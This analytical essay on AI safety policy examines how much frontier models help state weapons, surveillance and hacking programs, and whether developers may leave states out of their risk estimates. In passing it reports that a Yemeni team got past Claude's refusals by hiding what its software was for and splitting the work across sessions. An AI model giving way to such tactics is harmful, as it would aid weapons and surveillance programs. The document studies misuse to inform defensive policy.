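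Anthropic did not say who the users were. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (El Deeb, 2026) notes that they were in territory controlled by the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. It quotes a member of the Houthis' political bureau who called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the group would rely on open sources to develop weapons. If the users worked for the Houthis, their effort was close to a less advanced state program, because the Houthis govern much of northern Yemen, though most countries do not recognize them.

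It would also have had an ally, which is not among the usual four alternatives. A program that can get missiles or engineers from Iran gains less from a model than one that has to develop everything alone. But an ally can refuse, and an enemy can intercept shipments, so a missile designed at home may still be useful to a program with a generous supplier.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests. The team got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation tools that run offline, so the ban could not disable them. The same was true of the Chinese electronic warfare software.

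### A national surveillance system built by one consultant

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used the model to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain records, but the subscriber had the check for a court order removed from the part of the platform that writes the dossiers.

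The division of labor here fits the hypothesis, although monitoring a country's own phones is neither weapons development nor hacking in the usual sense. A government can get access to the phone networks, but Mali's intelligence service apparently lacked programmers. A private person with the same software would have had no network to connect it to.

Mali might have been able to buy a similar system. Anthropic links another platform, for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, to a commercial surveillance company. If vendors like this would have sold to Mali at a price it could afford, Claude mainly saved the service money and made it less dependent on foreign suppliers. Otherwise, Claude supplied something the service could not have obtained without it.

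The finished platform and its models run on the intelligence service's own machines. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the platform.

### Iran's weak offices and strong forces

Iran is much more advanced than either of these programs, with missiles, drones, a navy and experienced hackers. One Iran-linked user had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The handbooks included ship and aircraft identifiers, a list of websites that exposed ship movements, and a roster of American personnel taken from photo captions. The user also collected known software flaws in the kinds of equipment that ships carry.

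All the tracking data in this case, which Basu put first in a list of the most alarming, came from public sources. At most, Iran was short of analysts' time, and Claude did the collecting and sorting. The case still matters because Iran has weapons it could use with such a handbook, though Anthropic does not report that anyone did so.

Iran's domestic security offices look more like middling programs. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it links to Iranian paramilitary and security agencies. One unit, which claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, had Claude analyze more than 155,000 social media posts and pick out 39 opposition accounts. The other, a provincial office in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering and built tools for identifying people online. The two units shared no code or staff, but both used Claude to solve the same problems with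 a central case-management system.

A state can have several programs with unequal access to its talent. The Qom office evidently could not call on Iran's best programmers, or did not expect them to help. The same is probably true of a municipal police unit in China. Offices like these may gain as much as the whole program of a smaller country, but a developer that reasons from a country's overall strength will overlook them.

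The published gains for Iran's hackers are more ordinary. APT42, a government-backed group, used AI models to search for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Another Iran-linked user used Claude to build a system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Separately, that user tried to make malware harder to recognize. The Iranian activity that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 was propaganda, so it has little bearing on weapons or hacking.

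### North Korea's shortage of people

North Korea has some of the world's most successful hackers but lacks chips, a leading AI company and easy contact with the outside world. In February 2026 Google described a North Korean group that used Gemini in a long-running campaign of fake job offers, to gather public information and profile targets in the defense industry. The hackers already knew how to break in, and the model helped them learn about foreign companies and their employees.

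Google has also found North Korean and Iranian state groups using AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to stealing data. The finding does not show which stages had limited the groups before they used AI.

The bottleneck is clearer in an older case. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, which earns money for their government despite sanctions. Some could not write basic code or professional English without help. North Korea used to train such workers for years, and its training capacity had limited the scheme. Claude let the state use people who would otherwise have been of no use to it, and there are many such people.

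### Could an open-weight model have done the same?

The cases so far show what AI supplied, but a developer that relies on the low-uplift argument needs to know what its own model added beyond the alternatives. Nobody has repeated these tasks with an open-weight model, so the last column of this table is a judgment based on how the open models of the time performed in tests.

| Program | What it lacked | What the model supplied | Could an open-weight model of that date have done it? |
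|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, missiles | Software engineers | Guidance software, code review, analysis of a failed test | Probably much of it, with more errors |
| Mali, surveillance | Programmers | Design and code for a national platform | Probably, but more slowly; local models already run inside the platform |
| Iran, naval targeting | Analysts' time | Handbooks compiled from public data | Almost certainly |
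| Iran, Qom office | An engineering department | Tools for identifying people online | Probably, and with fewer refusals |
| North Korea, fake job offers | Knowledge of foreign companies and staff | Profiles of targets | Almost certainly |
| North Korea, remote workers | Programming skill and English | Help with applications and daily work | Partly, since open models were weaker in mid-2025 |

None of these programs would have needed its own servers, because many companies rent out open-weight models by the hour or by the word. These companies can read requests and close accounts, as Anthropic can, but the models they rent out are less likely to refuse than Anthropic's.

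Claude and Gemini probably added little beyond convenience for collecting and summarizing public information. Their benefit for software work is less clear. In CAISI's July tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at rewriting programs in another language, and a gap like that matters more to teams that catch fewer errors. Suppose the open model makes 20 serious errors in a project and the better model makes 10. Engineers who catch 90 percent of errors are left with two if they use the open model and one if they use the better model. A team that catches 30 percent is left with 14 or seven, so the better model reduces its remaining errors by seven rather than one.

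A program that uses a model because it has no engineers will also struggle to notice when a cheaper model gets something wrong. That is a reason to expect middling programs to gain from a particular frontier model and not just from AI in general. The Yemeni team had one copy of Claude check another's code, as people do when they can't check it themselves.

### Hacking doesn't clearly favor the middle

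In hacking, some very small operations gained a great deal. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist with virtually no organization used Claude against 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. At the other end of the scale, Midnight Blizzard used AI agents throughout its operations against governments and defense companies. Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in their goals, because both can use the same advanced abilities. That is a strong claim to base on selected cases, but the activist's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that well-staffed programs gain most.

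The most systematic evidence comes from December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. They classed the attackers on RAND's scale, from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. One scenario was at OC1, two at OC2, three at OC3, two at OC4 and one at OC5. For each, expected yearly harm is

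number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. Murray and colleagues followed the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They started from a baseline without useful AI, then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

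Nine human experts answered this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave estimates and ranges, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. A simulation then combined the estimates by drawing thousands of possible values from them, which produced a range for the total harm.

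The best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for amateurs sending deceptive emails. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage at OC5 and ransomware attacks on large companies at OC3. Murray and colleagues found no strong link between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI.

The fall for elite spies would support the low-uplift argument if it were real. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled operators and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average of the distribution they used is

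(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In an invented example, the low, most likely and high estimates for the baseline are 0, 10 and 100, which give a weighted average of about 23. If a simulated expert then answers 5, 12 and 20 for attackers with AI, the weighted average is about 12. The average nearly halves, even though the most likely value rises by a fifth, because the high estimate falls from 100 to 20. At least part of the reported fall is an artifact of this kind.

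The simulated experts were generally cautious. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts', and the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total harm more than ten times as large.

### How much this counts against the hypothesis

The largest increases did not appear around OC3 and OC4, which is weak evidence against the idea that middling attackers gain most in cyber. The evidence is weak because the scenarios differ in the attacker's task as well as skill. The amateurs send deceptive emails, which language models write very well, while the OC4 attackers sabotage power plants and similar facilities. A fair test would have attackers of every level attempt the same task.

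Only the study's OC4 and OC5 scenarios are about states, so it has three data points on the relevant part of the scale. It included only scenarios in which Murray and colleagues expected AI to help noticeably, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how often AI helps. Its baseline is a world without useful AI, so a program that could have used an open-weight model instead would show the same uplift as one that couldn't.

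The results also concern models that are now far behind current ones. In the large-facility sabotage scenario, the simulated experts estimated that 2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Expected harm rose steeply with the more capable AI, which is consistent with the sophisticated steps being the bottleneck. Late-2026 models are closer to that level of capability, so the ranking of scenarios may have changed.

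The claim that mid-level programs gain most is unproven for hacking and may be wrong. The argument is stronger for missiles, and probably for chemical and biological weapons, because those programs need physical facilities to use advice. But the evidence for these weapons consists of one failed rocket test and some history.

### Speed, number, cost and access

A frontier model can help a state program work faster, run more operations at once, spend less, or do something it could not do before. Different programs benefit from each of these gains, and treating them as one causes some of the confusion about which programs gain most.

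Large programs gain more in **number of operations**. If AI lets each trained operator run five intrusions a month instead of one, a unit of 10 people adds 40 intrusions a month and a unit of 200 adds 800. Running that many agents takes computing power, which a program with few chips can get by using a foreign product but not by downloading weights. In May 2026 Google described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI, and programs that already have many operators and targets are best placed to do this. In Murray and colleagues' results, however, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of added harm, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would bring more risk of detection.

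Speed matters to any program that can act on the result. The Yemeni team could start correcting its rocket on the day the test failed, but this helped only if it had another to fire. A large program with a production line gains more from the same quick answer.

Lower costs help most when a program is just short of affording a project. Suppose a guidance system needs $2 million of engineering and the program has $500,000. A model that cuts the cost to $400,000 makes the project possible. The same $1.6 million saving may make little difference to a rich program.

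Mid-level programs should benefit most from **access to something previously out of reach**, because that requires both a gap for the model to fill and enough capacity to use what the model provides. Murray and colleagues tested one version of this by asking whether AI lets attackers move on to larger, better-defended targets. They found little sign of it for ransomware groups. Among OC4 attackers, the number targeting large facilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially with the stronger AI, though successful attacks on large facilities rose less.

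Alternatives also reduce the gains in speed and access differently. An open-weight model that is 80 percent as fast removes most of the gain in speed. If a task requires a minimum level of skill, an open model removes none of the gain in access until it reaches that level, and then it removes all of it. A middling program may therefore depend completely on a frontier model for some months and then not need it at all. If it used those months to build tools, as the programs in Yemen and Mali did, it keeps the tools.

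### Which programs are left with a gain?

The table below combines this with the evidence on the four alternatives. "E" marks cells based mainly on tests, documented cases or published estimates, and "J" marks those based mainly on judgment. The countries and cases are examples, and one country can have offices in several rows. The last column covers what one frontier model adds beyond what the alternatives already provide. Almost all of it is judgment, because nobody has measured this for any state program.

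| Type of program | In-house expertise | Domestic models | Open-weight models | Stolen or copied models | Likely remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier, with leading AI companies (United States, China) | Deep (E) | At the frontier or some months behind (E) | Can run them at scale (E) | Able to steal and run them (J) | Small in access; possibly large in speed and number (J) |
| Strong, without leading AI companies (Russia) | Deep (E) | Well behind (E) | Usable, with fewer chips (E) | Able to steal them; harder to run at scale (J) | Moderate, mostly speed and number of cyber operations (J) |
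| Skilled but isolated (North Korea) | Strong in hacking and nuclear weapons (E) | None near the frontier (E) | Usable, but few copies at once (J) | Might steal them; could run few copies (J) | Moderate to large, including labor, language and computing power (J) |
| Middling and uneven (Iran) | Strong in some offices, thin in others (E) | None near the frontier (E) | Usable (J) | Theft uncertain (J) | Large for thinly staffed offices; smaller for the best units (J) |
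| Small, with equipment or access but few engineers (the Yemeni team, Mali's intelligence service) | Narrow (E) | None (J) | Usable; Mali's platform runs on local models (E) | Unlikely (J) | Large for software, until open models are good enough (J) |
| Minimal, with no laboratory or trained operators | Almost none (by definition) | None (J) | Available to rent, but of little use for weapons (J) | Very unlikely (J) | Small for weapons (J); possibly large for hacking, as lone attackers show (E) |

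## When may a safety argument leave state attackers out?

Nobody has measured how much a frontier model adds to a state program, but developers must still decide how their safety arguments treat states. They can leave states out of their description of what the safeguards withstand, or out of their estimate of the remaining risk. A reason that justifies one omission may not justify the other.

### The claim and the estimate

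A town that builds a sea wall for four-meter surges can say openly that a five-meter surge will go over it. The town may have stopped at four meters because a higher wall cost too much or because nobody knew how to build one. But the town's estimate of future flood damage has to include five-meter surges.

A developer can honestly say that its safeguards are meant for novices, but its estimate of residual risk should still include states. Suppose a model without safeguards would add 10 units of expected harm through novices and 6 through states, and the safeguards cut the novice figure to 1 but leave the state figure unchanged. The residual risk is then 7 units, and a developer that reported 1 would be leaving out most of it.

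Cost or infeasibility can justify leaving state attackers out of a claim about safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that, according to Anthropic, no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet keep out states that use chains of newly discovered software flaws, so a promise to stop them would be worthless. But if protection is infeasible, a state that tries to steal the model will probably succeed, which is a reason to raise the estimate of residual risk.

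A developer can leave states out of its risk estimate only if it has evidence that the model adds little to what states could do without it. Without that evidence, it can still release the model, but it should include a figure or range for the risk from states and argue that the benefits outweigh that risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to explain why benefits justify the risks it has identified, so a risk that nobody estimated could escape this requirement.

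The figure for states also changes over time. In the same blog post, Anthropic says it expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing sites vary in how secure they are and models improve faster than defenses. It adds that stricter customer checks and protections against distillation make it harder to get useful output through the product, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that tightens these controls should therefore raise its estimate of attempted theft, even if its security has not changed.

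### The case for relying on alternatives

A developer with limited staff should assign them where they prevent the most harm. Suppose a state program's expected harm is 10 units with no AI, 37 with the alternatives it can get, and 40 with the developer's model as well. Blocking all of the program's access to the model would prevent 3 units. If the same staff could prevent 9 units by cutting the expected harm from novices from 10 to 1, they should work on novices. A developer that compared its model with a world without AI would credit itself with preventing 30 units by blocking the state, and would wrongly assign the staff there.

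Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives some support to this priority in cyber. It finds that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, which would be a reason to concentrate on individuals. But the finding doesn't show that states gained little, since a state can use the same tools to expand its operations.

Restrictions also burden legitimate users, because state weapons scientists are hard to distinguish from other scientists. Suppose 10 of a model's 100,000 users in the life sciences work for weapons programs. A filter that flags 90 percent of those 10 and 1 percent of everyone else will flag nine weapons scientists and about 1,000 legitimate users. That might be worthwhile if the nine had no alternative, but if they can switch to an open-weight model the same day, the filter inconveniences about 1,000 people for very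 little benefit.

Anthropic's safeguards burden its customers. The company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because each request in a hacking campaign or weapons project may look harmless on its own. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data will lose some privacy. Mowshowitz, who takes the biological danger seriously, still calls the company's biology filters "draconian".

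Governments can also deal with other states in ways that companies can't, such as spying on a foreign program, negotiating with its government, restricting its supply of chips and retaliating. Rosen and Covino recommend that US intelligence agencies track adversaries' computing infrastructure, models and movements of technical talent. They also want the National Security Agency to work with AI developers on detecting threats.

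Nuclear power offers a precedent for leaving state attackers out. Since 1967, US regulations have not required nuclear plant operators to protect their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. National defense is the government's job, and a private company can hardly build a reactor to withstand an air force. But a public regulator made that exclusion and could consider whether the remaining risk was acceptable, whereas an AI developer usually makes the decision itself. The armed forces can also defend a nuclear plant during an attack, but nobody can recall a model's weights after they are stolen.

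A developer can't easily appeal to governments' better knowledge, because if only an intelligence agency knows what a secret program has, the developer doesn't know whether the program's alternatives are good enough. It could ask a government to check that they are. Anthropic already works with the US Department of Energy on assessing nuclear risks, which suggests that such an arrangement is practical.

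### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

In a 1975 essay, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's lunch. The bandits begin to feel guilty, so on the next raid each of them takes one bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and no villager would notice the loss of one. Every bandit can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anybody, although the villagers go just as hungry as before.

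Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts, and that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total. Developers whose models each add a little to the same weapons program can be in the same position.

The case is harder when two developers build equivalent models, either of which would raise expected harm from 10 units to 40 on its own. Neither model adds any harm given that the other exists. If that excuses each developer, nobody is responsible for the 30 units they caused together. The same excuse would cover any number of developers, and it would become more convincing as more of them built dangerous models.

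The reply is that a developer acting alone may achieve nothing. If one of the two developers withholds its model, the program uses the other's and expected harm stays at 40. It would be odd to require a developer to lose customers, and perhaps its influence over the industry, when doing so protects nobody.

How convincing this is depends on what the other developer would do. Suppose that holding back costs company A the equivalent of 6 units, and that company B would follow with probability p. A's restraint then prevents an expected

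30 × p

units, which is more than it costs if p is above 0.2. A single rival with similar worries might well be that likely to follow. But if there are five rivals, each with an even chance of following and all deciding independently, the chance that all five do so is about 3 percent. A's restraint would then prevent less than one unit.

A company's public statements can also affect p. If A announces that its model does no harm because B's model exists, it gives B an excuse to carry on. Saying that it would hold back if others did, and explaining how they could check, makes an agreement easier.

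A developer may be justified in releasing a model because withholding it would be futile unless other developers did the same, and still have a duty to report the total risk and work for common rules. In early 2026 GovAI argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation because the company itself blames a collective action problem for much of what it cannot promise. GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less than this reasoning called for, but accepted that the political climate was difficult.

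### What the policies require

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly meets Glover's objection by defining absolute risk as the risk the industry as a whole would impose "if all AI developers had models and practices similar to ours". A company can't reduce this figure by pointing to a rival, because the definition assumes that the rival behaves the same way.

Anthropic reported both the marginal and the absolute risk from automated research, and rated both very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work. That made it easy to report both. It would be harder for a capable model when many others are equally capable, because its marginal risk might be low and its absolute risk high.

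METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In Anthropic's own survey, none of 16 technical staff thought Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but their median estimate was that it raised their productivity by 100 percent. METR doubts that people answer such surveys accurately. If the figure is even roughly right, a model that is far from replacing researchers can still double what they produce. A state weapons laboratory might gain in the same way.

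Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic must make the extra disclosures only if it finds, by its own assessment, that the industry's absolute risk is high. Both of its 2026 risk reports rated every priority risk as low or very low. Neither treated offensive hacking as a separate risk category, so a model could greatly help a state hacking unit without triggering the disclosures. The Trust may also ask for an outside review of a risk report, but according to Mowshowitz, it did not ask for one of the August report.

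According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy has come to give more weight to the conduct of other developers. The original 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version also let Anthropic loosen them if any other developer was on track to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI warns that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published with the 2026 rewrite of the policy, points out that Anthropic could always have revised its commitments, though readers easily got the impression that they were binding.

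GovAI describes Anthropic as having moved from a high standard that it might lower if others did less to a lower standard that it will raise if others do more or if it has a clear lead. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic must match them. Both commitments apply only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that transformed a state weapons program without crossing that threshold would trigger neither.

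OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause.

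The last condition limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose safeguard strength runs from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a reckless company releases an equally capable model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. It could argue that overall risk had barely changed, because states and everyone else would otherwise use the other model. A third developer could then make the same argument by citing both of them. Public acknowledgment would at least let outsiders see this happening. OpenAI's leadership decides on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee, whereas Anthropic's rule requires the full board and an outside body to agree when marginal risk plays a major role.

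Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective action problem, because one company's protections are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* says that certain safeguards would effectively reduce society's risk only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection.

Securing one model does little when several are interchangeable, since a thief can pick the least protected one. It helps more when one model is well ahead. Keeping a hostile state from getting Claude Mythos Preview would have helped during the five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, however well other companies protected their own models.

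### Have governments taken over the problem?

A developer that leaves state attackers out of its safety argument because it expects governments to handle them should check that governments are doing so. In spring 2026, Rosen and Covino described the testing of companies' internal models as voluntary and uneven. Existing agreements seemed to cover only models meant for public release, but a state may most want to steal an internal one. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it planned never to release. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of this model would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic was still protecting the model's weights only to the ASL-3 standard.

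The US government has intervened more forcefully on access to products. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a June executive order set out a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

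US officials may have used export controls, which restrict what reaches foreigners, because they believed foreign states would gain a great deal from these models. But they may instead have been worried about foreign criminals, wanted to test the models first, or sought leverage over the company. Export controls may also have been the fastest legal power available, given that the order itself created no license that officials could refuse. Only the department's stated grounds, not its choice of legal tool, could show which of these reasons applied.

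A belief that access matters would also not show how much it matters. If the withdrawal shut out a state program that would have worked twice as fast with the models, the 19 days set that program back by about nine and a half days. The withdrawal would not have slowed a program that already had a stolen copy.

The US government's use of AI is better evidence of what a strong state sees in a frontier model. In February 2026 Anthropic described Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had trained to refuse less often in classified settings, often for national security work. The United States has deep expertise and can run any open-weight model, yet its agencies wanted this one. Much of the work may have been ordinary paperwork. But a developer that sells its model to one powerful government for national security work should be slow to assume that another would have no use for it.

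### A test for leaving states out

A developer that wants to leave a state program out of its risk estimate should write down six things before it releases the model:

- The type of program, such as a hacking unit with trained operators and a few dozen servers. "States" is too broad.
- The bottleneck that limits this program.
- The alternative that the program would use, and who supplies it.
- The evidence that the alternative is as good at the bottleneck, including how much the program would gain from using both together.
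- The date on which the claim expires.
- The finding that would overturn the claim.

A safety argument that doesn't specify the type of program can be wrong about what limits that program. Anthropic's February report says it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons partly because a lack of materials limits nuclear weapons more than a lack of knowledge does. That reasoning, like the Frontier Model Forum's similar finding, doesn't hold for a government that makes its own nuclear material.

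The claim should expire soon. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and that interval is a reasonable upper limit on how long claims about other companies' models should last. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that AI performance doubles every four months. They also recommend that the government define warning signs in advance and tie them to responses, such as stronger export controls or more money for automated defense. A developer could do the same, for instance by agreeing to reopen the claim whenever it releases a better model.

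If a company writes down in advance what finding would overturn its safety argument, that finding is harder to explain away later. Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a company's danger threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants them to meet a much higher standard when a release is waiting.

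Here is the test applied to two claims:

| | A claim that passes | A claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | As of October 2026, a stolen copy of Mythos Preview adds little for a state hacking unit | Mythos 5 adds little for a state biological weapons program |
| Type of program | Trained operators, with servers that can run a large model | Expert team with a government laboratory |
| Bottleneck | Turning software flaws into working attacks | Not identified; possibly the time of a few specialists |
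| Alternative | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | The program's own scientists |
| Evidence that it is as good | Anthropic found the two models comparable; Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, when Mythos Preview was six months old | None; no trial compared the same experts with and without the model |
| Expiry | January 2027, and no extension to newer models | None given |
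| Overturning finding | Mythos Preview, alone or combined with GLM-5.3, succeeds clearly more often than GLM-5.3 alone | Evidence that the model supplies something the scientists lack |

The claim about Mythos Preview passes partly because it is narrow. It would have failed in July, because GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model CAISI had compared with Mythos Preview, was far behind it on ExploitBench. The claim also doesn't cover the stronger models Anthropic has released since. A state with too few chips to run GLM-5.3 is barely an exception, since it would probably struggle to run the stolen model too.

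Nobody has published a test of the two models working together. Anthropic could easily run such a test, because it owns one model and can download the other.

The claim can be used to decide how much to spend on protecting Mythos Preview now. But it can't show that Anthropic's work has added little to what state hackers can do, because Anthropic has accused GLM-5.3's developer of copying hacking skills from Claude Opus 4.6.

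The claim about Mythos 5 would fail even if the table had no blanks, because Anthropic reported that the public version of the model could give a weapons developer capabilities available nowhere else. The evidence on its successor doesn't support the claim either. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of Anthropic's case for that model depends on its weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment, which a state program's senior scientists can partly make up for.

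Anthropic may still be right to offer Mythos 5 to selected users. But it would have to include state biological weapons programs in its risk estimate, probably as a wide range, and argue that the benefits justify the risk.
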